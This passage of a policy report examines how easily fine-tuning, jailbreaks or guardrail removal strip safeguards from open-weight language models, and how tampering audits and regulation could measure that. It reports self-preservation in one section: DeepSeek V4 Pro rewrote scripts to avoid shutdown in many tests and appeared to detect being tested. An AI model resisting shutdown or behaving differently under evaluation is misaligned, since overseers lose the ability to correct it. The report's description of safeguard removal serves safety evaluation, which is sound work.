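This argument fails once the altered model is dangerous, because the developer then has to know how many people could produce it. OpenAI's researchers wrote that even small open models might reach the High capability level if progress continued at a similar pace, and that safe releases would then probably require new approaches, including ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks. A developer who relied on such a safeguard would have to measure how much effort it takes to defeat.

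The margin was already small in 2025. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, which it released a few weeks before gpt-oss, as High in biology and chemistry. Open models have improved since then. On GPQA Diamond, the hard science exam that Prime Intellect used, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1% without tools. Inkling scored 87.2% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 88.8%, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026). A general science exam doesn't measure dangerous ability, but the reassuring result for gpt-oss may not hold for these models.

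OpenAI released two models and ran the hostile fine-tuning on the larger, more capable one, which is the right choice for finding the worst case. An audit of how easily safeguards can be removed would have to include both, because the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory and a hobbyist would find it much easier to alter. The audit would also have to use the exact weights planned for release, while OpenAI tested a nearly finished version that it expected to have similar abilities.

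### The outside review

Before it ran the final tests, OpenAI asked several outside groups to comment on its method, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR (2025) saw an early draft, a description of the training data, and results from the same kind of fine-tuning on o4-mini, but it did not alter gpt-oss itself.

METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight as adopted and one as partly addressed. The changes improved the study. METR asked for refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, so that readers could tell a refusal from a lack of ability, and OpenAI added results for the version of the model with only its refusals removed. METR also asked for further checks on the test that measures how well models find errors in procedures, because an earlier version had overestimated performance. OpenAI corrected the test and reran all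 the models.

OpenAI only partly addressed one of METR's recommendations, which was to set clear criteria for what counts as High, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process". It later said that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them with METR.

This weakens the comparison with o3. The study is reassuring largely because the altered gpt-oss did no better than a model that OpenAI had rated below High. But METR notes that o3 was close to the threshold, having already beaten the experts on three of the four biology tests. Outsiders can check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from the level at which OpenAI would have withheld the weights.

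OpenAI also kept the review narrow. Recommendations had to be practical within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model or consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and then publishes the new weights. This could give others a more dangerous model, even if the start-up meant no harm.

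### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

Thinking Machines released the weights of Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, on July 15, 2026. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), it held back the weights of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing them. It released those weights on July 30.

The company tested both models in three ways. Its own staff measured dangerous knowledge and skills, general misuse, and responses to harmful text, images and audio in 17 languages. Four outside organisations then got early access to Inkling:

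- Scale AI looked for general misuse that broke the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users, including on suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI, the group behind the Safety Gap Toolkit, tested for help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was being tested.

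The remaining part was a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst the model could do. Thinking Machines says in the model card that it used "refusal-suppressed variants" to estimate what Inkling can do without safeguards. Most developers don't report even this much, but the company published neither the budget nor the scores, so readers can't tell how hard it was to alter the weights or how capable the altered model became.

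Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open models pose. The company writes that, as well as comparing abilities, it considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising and running it, could make harmful abilities easier to use. A figure for the effort needed to remove Inkling's safeguards would have been valuable, because it is close to a measure of how easy the model is to customise.

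A developer can reasonably assess a model's marginal risk without measuring how much effort it takes to remove its safeguards, since attackers can turn to an equally capable open model. But this assessment requires good information about the existing models, and most of their developers have published no tampering results.

Judging a new model only against existing open models also allows risk to build up. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher than the best existing one on a test of dangerous ability, and its developer calls the difference immaterial. After ten releases, the best open model scores 30 points higher, although no single release added a material risk. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* warns of this and recommends that developers consider absolute risk too. OpenAI tested its model against an absolute standard, the High threshold, although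 it kept the threshold secret. Thinking Machines stated its conclusion only relative to other open models.

The company found that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests framed as role-play or phrased indirectly. It advises people who build products with the model to add their own filters. Those filters would not hinder anyone who downloads the weights and misuses them.

Inkling needs at least two terabytes of chip memory at full precision and 600 gigabytes when compressed. A compressed Inkling-Small fits on a single high-end chip, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). Far more people could therefore run and alter it. The model cards don't give separate safety scores for the compressed copies. Compression sometimes weakens refusals, so those copies needed their own tests.

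### Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek commissioned its assessment from Concordia AI, which runs a platform in China for monitoring the risks of advanced models. Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests. DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and could not revise or veto the findings. The assessment came out on November 26, 2026, more than three months after the weights appeared on Hugging Face on August 13, according to NVIDIA (2026).

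Concordia AI tested the model on cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control, with and without guardrails. In all five areas, the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best closed and open models. For example, it could help people find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

The model's safeguards did less well. When the testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails recovered 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. In May, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) had used prompts alone to get past an earlier version's safeguards on 98% to 100% of dangerous requests in every subject they tested (*Security Stress Test*, a FAR.AI study).

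The guardrails also changed how the model behaved when nobody was trying to misuse it. It rewrote scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant tests without the guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia AI cautions that the model often seemed to recognise shutdown tests as tests, so these rates may not carry over to real use.

With guardrails on, the model was as safe as comparable open models or safer, but that result doesn't apply to the downloaded weights.

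### Removing guardrails is not the same as changing weights

Concordia AI reached the model only through an API, a connection that lets a program send prompts and receive answers. Its testers could measure the model with the guardrails off, but they could not change the weights that way. Each kind of test corresponds to a different user:

| Condition tested | What an attacker can change | Who is in this position |
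|---|---|---|
| Service with guardrails | Prompts | A customer of a guarded service |
| Service without guardrails | Prompts | Someone who has just downloaded the weights |
| Altered weights | Prompts and weights | Someone who has tampered with the model, or downloaded a copy that someone else altered |

Testing a model without guardrails is better than testing the guarded service, because it covers only the safeguards included in the download. However, it doesn't measure how easily those safeguards can be removed, because the testers don't tamper with the model.

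A test without guardrails can therefore show that a model's safeguards are weak, but not that they are strong. For DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, the large falls show that people can often get harmful answers from the downloaded model without tampering. Altering the weights could make matters worse, because an attacker would no longer need to find a jailbreak for each kind of request and could train the model in a dangerous subject, as OpenAI did. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning nearly always recovered at least as much hazardous knowledge as the best prompts.

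Concordia AI could have tested this, because the weights had been public for more than three months when its assessment appeared. Fine-tuning a model of this size takes a lot of hardware, which may be one reason it didn't.

A claim that a tester "removed the safeguards" may mean that the tester switched off a filter, used a jailbreak or retrained the model. Only retraining tests how well the model's refusals withstand changes to its weights.

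### What other developers have reported

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues published a survey of what developers disclose. They read the technical report or model card for the most popular 2025 release from each of the ten organisations whose language models had the most downloads on Hugging Face as of October 15, 2025. They also included six image and video models that people often use to make deepfakes.

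| Topic | Language models whose reports mention it (out of 10) | Image and video models (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tests of the model after tampering | 1 | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies | 0 | 0 |

Only gpt-oss had tampering tests. The others, including Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Z.AI's GLM-4.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano, had none. The lack of tests for image models is striking because, as Casper and colleagues point out, altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

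A developer that doesn't mention tests may still have run them. Casper and colleagues offer three possible explanations: developers do not use these techniques, they use them without reporting it, or the techniques are not yet good enough. Among these developers, Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia each published a different kind of protection, a separate filter model to run alongside their main one.

Developers face little outside pressure to publish more. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, public rankings of ability are updated within hours of a model's release, but developers test safety in private, against their own standards, and do not have to publish the results.

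Inkling's fine-tuning study appeared after the survey and was reported in far less detail than OpenAI's. OpenAI has also released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models for sorting content by safety rules (heise online, *OpenAI Releases New Open-Weight Reasoning Model*). OpenAI made them by fine-tuning gpt-oss, so they probably give an attacker little that the original weights don't.

The survey does not cover the 2026 versions of Gemma, Qwen, GLM or Nemotron, or any version of Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Thinking Machines' two model cards include comparable safety scores for some of these newer models. All of the scores are for models with unaltered weights. Here, unlike with the harm scores in earlier sections, a higher StrongREJECT score means a safer model. FORTRESS tests models on both adversarial and harmless prompts, and a low score on the harmless ones means the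 model refuses too much.

| Open model | StrongREJECT | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 98.6% | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 98.7% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 99.4% | 77.3% | 95.4% |
| Inkling-Small | 98.4% | 71.6% | 96.9% |
| GLM 5.2 | 98.5% | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99.8% | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.5% | 54.1% | 98.3% |
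| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.6% | 36.0% | 98.5% |

The eight models score almost the same on StrongREJECT, but their scores differ widely on adversarial prompts, where DeepSeek V4 Pro's falls to less than half of Inkling's. If prompts alone can reveal such differences between models that looked equally safe, fine-tuning might reveal others, and the models might rank in a different order.

Governments have tested at least one of the newer models before its weights were released. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026) describes a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 that the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published on July 23, 2026. The two institutes found that the model's existing safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations. Moonshot AI released the weights a few days later, so the finding could have informed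 that decision. But because these safeguards had already failed, the assessment did not show how hard it would be to remove better ones.

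## Who audits, what is published and how results bear on release

A tampering audit requires access to the model's weights, not just the API access that Concordia AI used to test DeepSeek V4 Pro. The auditor needs the weights before release, while the developer can still change the model or hold it back.

### The access an auditor needs

Tse and colleagues wrote their November 2026 framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. They argue that an audit of an open-weight model requires full access to its weights and internal states. They also want developers to treat tests under hostile fine-tuning as necessary before release.

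A single set of weights isn't enough for everything an audit has to measure. The auditor needs:

- the exact weights planned for release, and every compressed copy the developer will publish
- a version without safety training, and one without any added defence, to separate the damage an attack does from the damage the defence did
- a description of what the developer filtered out of the training data, to know which knowledge should be missing
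- enough chips to fine-tune the model, and several weeks to use them

Few non-profit evaluators own machines that could fine-tune a model the size of Inkling, so the developer will often have to lend them some.

If the audit runs on the developer's machines, the developer can watch the attacks, including any the auditor meant to keep secret, and train the next model to resist them. If the auditor takes a copy of the weights away, someone could steal it. That would matter little if the developer published the same weights a week later, but a great deal if the developer decided not to release them because of the audit. Rented servers that neither side fully controls are a reasonable compromise, provided that the developer can't read the logs and the auditor can't copy the weights out. The auditor should delete its own altered copies when the work is finished, because they are more dangerous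 than the original.

Auditors also need to show that they tested the same model that was released. They can publish a checksum, a short code computed from the weight files, so that anyone who downloads the model can confirm that it is the version they tested.

### Keeping the auditor independent

Outside testers have repeatedly broken defences that developers had reported as strong, so an audit by the developer's own staff is weak evidence that safeguards are hard to remove. But hiring an outside auditor doesn't guarantee independence, because the developer may still choose the auditor, set the fee, limit the scope or control what the auditor publishes.

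DeepSeek gave up some of this control in its agreement with Concordia AI, but it still chose and paid the auditor. Any developer that does this can pick a more lenient auditor next time. Developers could instead pay into a common fund and let a public body assign the auditor. Or a government institute could run the tests itself, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, although a company may not want to give unreleased weights to a foreign government.

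Concordia AI has several roles that may conflict. It wrote the November framework with Z.AI, whose models the framework would cover. It also wrote a general framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and DeepSeek's own policy now refers to that framework's red-line categories, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek also paid Concordia AI for an assessment. An organisation that helps to write the standard and earns fees for applying it has reasons to stay on good terms with developers, though nothing suggests that Concordia AI softened its findings. The result would be easier to trust if a second auditor repeated part of the work.

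### What to publish and what to hold back

Developers can't repair weights they have already published, so audits can't follow the usual practice for software flaws, in which security researchers tell the maker, wait for a repair and then publish the details. Instructions for an attack stay useful for as long as people use the model, so the confidential part of an audit may have to stay confidential for years.

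The one-page report form described earlier would fit in a public model card. A division could look like this:

| Public model card | Confidential annex |
|---|---|
| Removal cost, with the harm level and capability penalty | The settings of the attacks that worked |
| Attack classes, number of tries and number of successes | Training examples, prompts and code |
| Budget, and the date of the prices behind it | Test questions and marking schemes |
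| Capability after removal, in broad bands | Exact scores and the altered model's answers |
| Who did the audit, who paid, and what access they had | Confidential information about particular threats |
| The release decision and the reasons for it | Notes that a second tester would need to repeat the work |

Some entries could go in either column. Attackers can learn where to start from a statement that one class of attack is far cheaper than the rest. This hardly matters for common methods, because thousands of altered models already exist and automated tools are public. But if the auditor finds a new method, they could publish its cost on the card and describe the method only in the annex.

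Scores after tampering are also sensitive, since an attacker could use exact figures for every open model to choose which one to download. Broad bands reveal less and are precise enough for most readers. The public card should include the full result for ordinary fine-tuning, because companies that adapt the model need to know that their own training may weaken its refusals.

Tse and colleagues add that estimates of remaining risk are less certain for open-weight models than for models behind an API, partly because reviewers can mistake a fragile safeguard for a durable one. They want developers to report this greater uncertainty with the estimate. For a removal cost, this means stating that the figure is an upper bound.

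### How the November 2026 framework sorts releases

Tse and colleagues divide models into three zones:

| Zone | Remaining risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for copies that other people have stripped or retrained | Releases the weights in full, with documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra protection | Releases in stages, limits access to approved users, or offers an API while it considers releasing the weights |
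| Red | Crosses a red line, meaning an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable | Suspends the release |

To classify a model, the developer weighs what the model makes possible, who might misuse it, where people will run it, and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues measure ability by what a well-resourced attacker could extract from the weights, and conclude that a danger threshold should be set at a lower level of ability for open-weight models than for closed ones.

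How hard safeguards are to remove does not affect whether a model qualifies for the green zone, because copies without safeguards must also be acceptable. It matters in the yellow zone, where the remaining risk depends largely on whether safety training survives further training. Tse and colleagues do not specify an attack budget, capability penalty or level of harm, so a developer could run one short fine-tune and report that it had simulated tampering.

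Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access and opened an API. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, so it could have stopped the release at any earlier stage.

The framework reserves its most intensive evaluation, including third-party audits, for open models that exceed the best closed ones. Models at the same level get standard tests, and those well below get lighter ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro would not have needed an outside audit under this rule, because Concordia AI found that its dangerous abilities were below those of the best closed models. This threshold is too high, because a model could trail the best closed system and still be the most dangerous one that anyone can download.

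### DeepSeek's policy of December 3, 2026

A week after Concordia AI's assessment, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The company still intends to release weights, but it now approves their release separately from the model's use on its website and API, so it may offer a model online without making it available for download.

DeepSeek assesses each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that in each area DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in the release channel reduce the risk enough. DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and leading closed models, and assigns a tier for each area. The tiers are separate because a model with a modest overall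 ranking could still lead in one dangerous area.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | An analysis against red lines, protective measures, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
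| L3 | At or above leading closed models | No release unless the red-line analysis finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally. The committee must also approve |

Every model that DeepSeek plans to open-source must be tested in all four areas without service-level guardrails, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability.

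The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they come from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek keeps the teams that evaluate safety apart from those that manage releases. That separation should help, but people who build and sell the model still sit on the committee that approves its release.

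For each release, DeepSeek will publish a model card. The card or accompanying technical report must include a statement that the company has assessed the model under the policy. The statement lists the risk areas covered, summarises the results (including any from outside testers) and gives the reasons for the decision. Most developers in Casper and colleagues' survey published much less.

### What the policy leaves open

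DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits, and it has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. 程 says that how to measure that margin is an unsolved problem. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

The published accounts also don't describe any test in which DeepSeek would alter the weights. Without one, a model could be placed in the wrong tier. Suppose a new model gives useful help with 10% of dangerous requests before tampering and 70% after, while the strongest existing open model helps with 30% before and 50% after. The new model would be placed in L1 because it looks weaker when both are tested untampered, but it is the more dangerous of the two after tampering and belongs in at least L2. Using exams that models rarely refuse would reduce this problem but not remove it.

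For L2 models, DeepSeek favors protective measures that still work after release, but it can't know which ones do unless somebody tries to remove them.

A tampering audit could also turn the L3 margin into a number. In the notation used earlier, with R for the harm score at the red line:

margin = R − H*(b, d)

If the red line is a harm score of 0.60 and the model scores 0.20 without guardrails, the margin appears to be 0.40. But if the worst score after tampering is 0.57, the margin is only 0.03, and with an error of 0.05 on the harm score there may be no margin. That score depends on the attack budget b, so DeepSeek would have to publish b too.

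The tier boundaries also shift, because they depend on other companies' models. A model in L2 today falls into L1 when a competitor publishes a stronger one, even though its own abilities haven't changed. Progress in closed models likewise raises the threshold for L3. The red-line analysis in L2 and L3 guards against this shift, but the reported conditions for L1 don't include such an analysis. DeepSeek says it will record each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. That record could reveal a slow build-up of risk, but someone would have to act on it.

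### What governments require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most advanced ones, to evaluate them and to carry out and document adversarial testing. Publishing the weights does not exempt developers. The European Commission (2025) says developers can rely on the Safety and Security chapter of the Act's Code of Practice to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

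The July 2025 chapter comes close to requiring a tampering test. Signatories commit to safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, and the text gives fine-tuning attacks as an example. They must consider how they will distribute the model. They also commit to independent outside evaluation, with exceptions. But the chapter prescribes no classes of tampering, attack budget or capability penalty, so two developers could run very different tests and both say they had complied.

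European law can also treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider, if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggested a threshold of one-third of the compute used to train the original model. Removing refusals can take less than a millionth of the original compute, so people who do this would rarely reach the threshold.

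In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 asks companies to share powerful new models with the government before release. The administration completed a voluntary testing framework in August. According to people familiar with the matter, it covers only closed American models with leading abilities in cybersecurity and hacking, and exempts open-weight models (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). The White House had no plans that month to publish the framework (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). By September, a coalition from the left and right was calling for its publication, and the administration had shown it to few open-source developers (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, could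 apply to open weights, but it is voluntary guidance.

China has had binding rules for generative AI services since 2023, and they apply to both open and closed models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that these rules mainly concern content control, intellectual property and users' rights. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has an AI Safety Governance Framework, which Tse and colleagues call version 2.0 in their text but cite as version 3.0, from September 2026. As they describe it, TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and security duties, and state which uses they prohibit.

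| Measure | Binding? | Applies to open weights? | Specifies a tampering test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act is, the code is not | Yes, with the safety duties limited to models with systemic risk | No, though the code mentions fine-tuning attacks |
| US testing framework, 2026 | No | No, according to press reports | Unknown, as the text was still secret in September |
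| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | It can | No |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| TC260 framework | No | Yes | None among the recommendations that Tse and colleagues describe |

A developer can therefore release an open-weight model in any of these places without a standard measurement of how hard its safeguards are to remove. The EU comes closest to requiring one, and could do so by adding a protocol to an existing duty.

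### The case for a required audit

The argument for making audits compulsory has five premises: release is irreversible, safeguards can be removed, the difficulty of removing them varies, tests can detect that variation, and the results should change what developers do.

Once a model's weights are released, nobody can recall every copy. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a ban could still do a lot, because people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face and run them on rented servers, and American law reaches many of these companies. He has a point about the largest models, which few people can run at home, but smaller ones are harder to contain. People discovered only after release that the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 could produce child sexual abuse material, and copies kept circulating after its withdrawal,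 according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. A decision before release can keep a dangerous model from spreading at all, while a later ban can make it less convenient to get.

A good audit result may give false confidence, because researchers will find new attacks after release. Developers should therefore treat the result as an upper bound on how hard the safeguards are to remove, and leave a margin, but without the audit they would know even less. They should also correct the published figure when an easier attack appears, so that companies hosting the model can respond and developers can test the next model against that attack before release. DeepSeek already plans to follow public research on its released models.

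Audits are useful even when safeguards can be removed, because they also measure what a model can do once those safeguards are gone. If every safeguard fails, that ability should decide whether the model is released. Some critics call testing safeguards pointless because attackers will use a different version of the model from the one that passed. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or distilling them into other models. That comparison is weak, because a company that sells fine-tuning can screen the data and close accounts.

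MacCarthy's own example shows why it isn't enough to test whether a model is willing to answer. A researcher at CivAI, a non-profit, asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. The anecdote doesn't show whether the answer would have worked, which is what the developer most needs to know.

The effort needed to remove a safeguard depends on its type, as the difference between trained refusals and filtered training data shows. It varies much less among models that rely on refusals alone, and nearly all of these fail with little effort. A full search for the easiest attack is therefore most useful when a developer claims to have something stronger than refusal training. For other models, one quick successful attack is enough, and the auditor can spend the remaining time testing capability.

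Tests can detect large differences, such as the twentyfold gap that Glarou and Jaggi measured between filtering and their own defence, but not small ones. They will also become less reliable once money depends on the results. A developer might train against the known attacks, submit a version other than the one it releases, or look for a lenient auditor. Secret attacks, checksums and auditors that the developer doesn't choose each make one of these tricks harder. These measures can't rule out gaming, which will affect a rule based on a precise figure more than one based only on whether removal is easy.

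The most disputed premise is that audit results should change release decisions. If an equally dangerous model is already available, withholding another one achieves little. This is a fair argument for auditing models that add no new danger more lightly, as long as the comparison is between tampered versions of both models. DeepSeek treats L1 in roughly this way. The argument doesn't apply to a model that would become the most dangerous one available.

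A full audit would be expensive for small developers. The invented audit in the report form cost $110,000, which is about 0.1% of the budget of a $100 million model but 11% of the budget of a $1 million one. A rule could apply only to models that match or exceed the strongest open model in a dangerous area. This would exempt almost all small developers, except the occasional team that trains an existing model on specialist biology or cyberattack data. A quick test of a model's abilities with its safeguards removed would show whether the rule covers it.

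A voluntary system also puts careful developers at a disadvantage. In the opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They note that within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. They want shared standards with stricter conditions for more capable models, and suggest that some weights might go only to verified users. MacCarthy would make safety review a condition of access to the American market for all models, open or closed, foreign or domestic. Without such a condition, a rule in one country would mostly affect developers there, and users could download an unaudited model from somewhere else.

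### Three ways to use the result

A regulator, or a developer writing its own policy, could require only that audit results be disclosed. It could instead set a pass mark, such as a minimum cost of removing the safeguards, or use the results to limit how much safeguards count as mitigation in estimates of a release's risk.

A hypothetical example with two models illustrates how the choices differ. After the safeguards are removed, experts mark the models' answers in a dangerous subject. The developer considers any model that scores above 50% too dangerous to release.

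| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of removing refusals | $50 | $12,000 |
| Essential points correct after removal | 10% | 70% |
| Disclosure only | The developer decides | The developer decides |
| Pass mark of $10,000 | Not released | Released |
| Limit on mitigation credit | Released | Not released |

Disclosure is the easiest option to introduce. It lets customers and researchers compare models, and it embarrasses a developer that makes claims its audit doesn't support. But a developer can still publish an alarming result and release the model anyway. Disclosure works best when others can act on the information, which few people can do after an open-weight release.

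The pass mark gives the wrong result for both models. It blocks X, which could do little harm even with its refusals removed, and allows Y, whose refusals anyone with $12,000 could remove. If the mark were based on how much correct dangerous help a model gives after an attack, X would pass, because no attack on its refusals would bring it to that level, but Y would still pass too. Any pass is also valid only until someone finds a cheaper attack, and a single threshold gives developers an exact target to aim for.

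Under a limit on mitigation credit, the assessor ignores the released model's own harm score and uses H*(b, d), the worst score that tampering reached within a plausible attacker's budget b and with capability penalty d. In the report form's example, the released model scored 0.05. With a 10% capability penalty, the assessor would instead use 0.45 for an attacker with $100 and 0.81 for one with $5,000. Because one person can share a stripped copy with everyone, b should be the budget of the richest attacker likely to publish one, not that of a typical user. For most models today, the assessor would therefore give almost no credit for refusals.

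Filtered training data could count for more, but only on the subjects the developer filtered and only against attackers who lack the resources to restore the knowledge. Service-level guardrails would count towards approval of the API but not of the weights. DeepSeek's separate approvals already allow for that distinction.

A limit of this kind still requires someone to choose the budget and decide how much harm is acceptable, and developers will argue for low budgets. Requiring the model card to state these choices at least makes them visible. The limit also gives developers a reason to work on better safeguards, since a defence that outsiders can't remove within the budget would let them release a more capable model. A pass mark might make sense later, if some defence survives years of attempts to remove it by people who didn't help build it.
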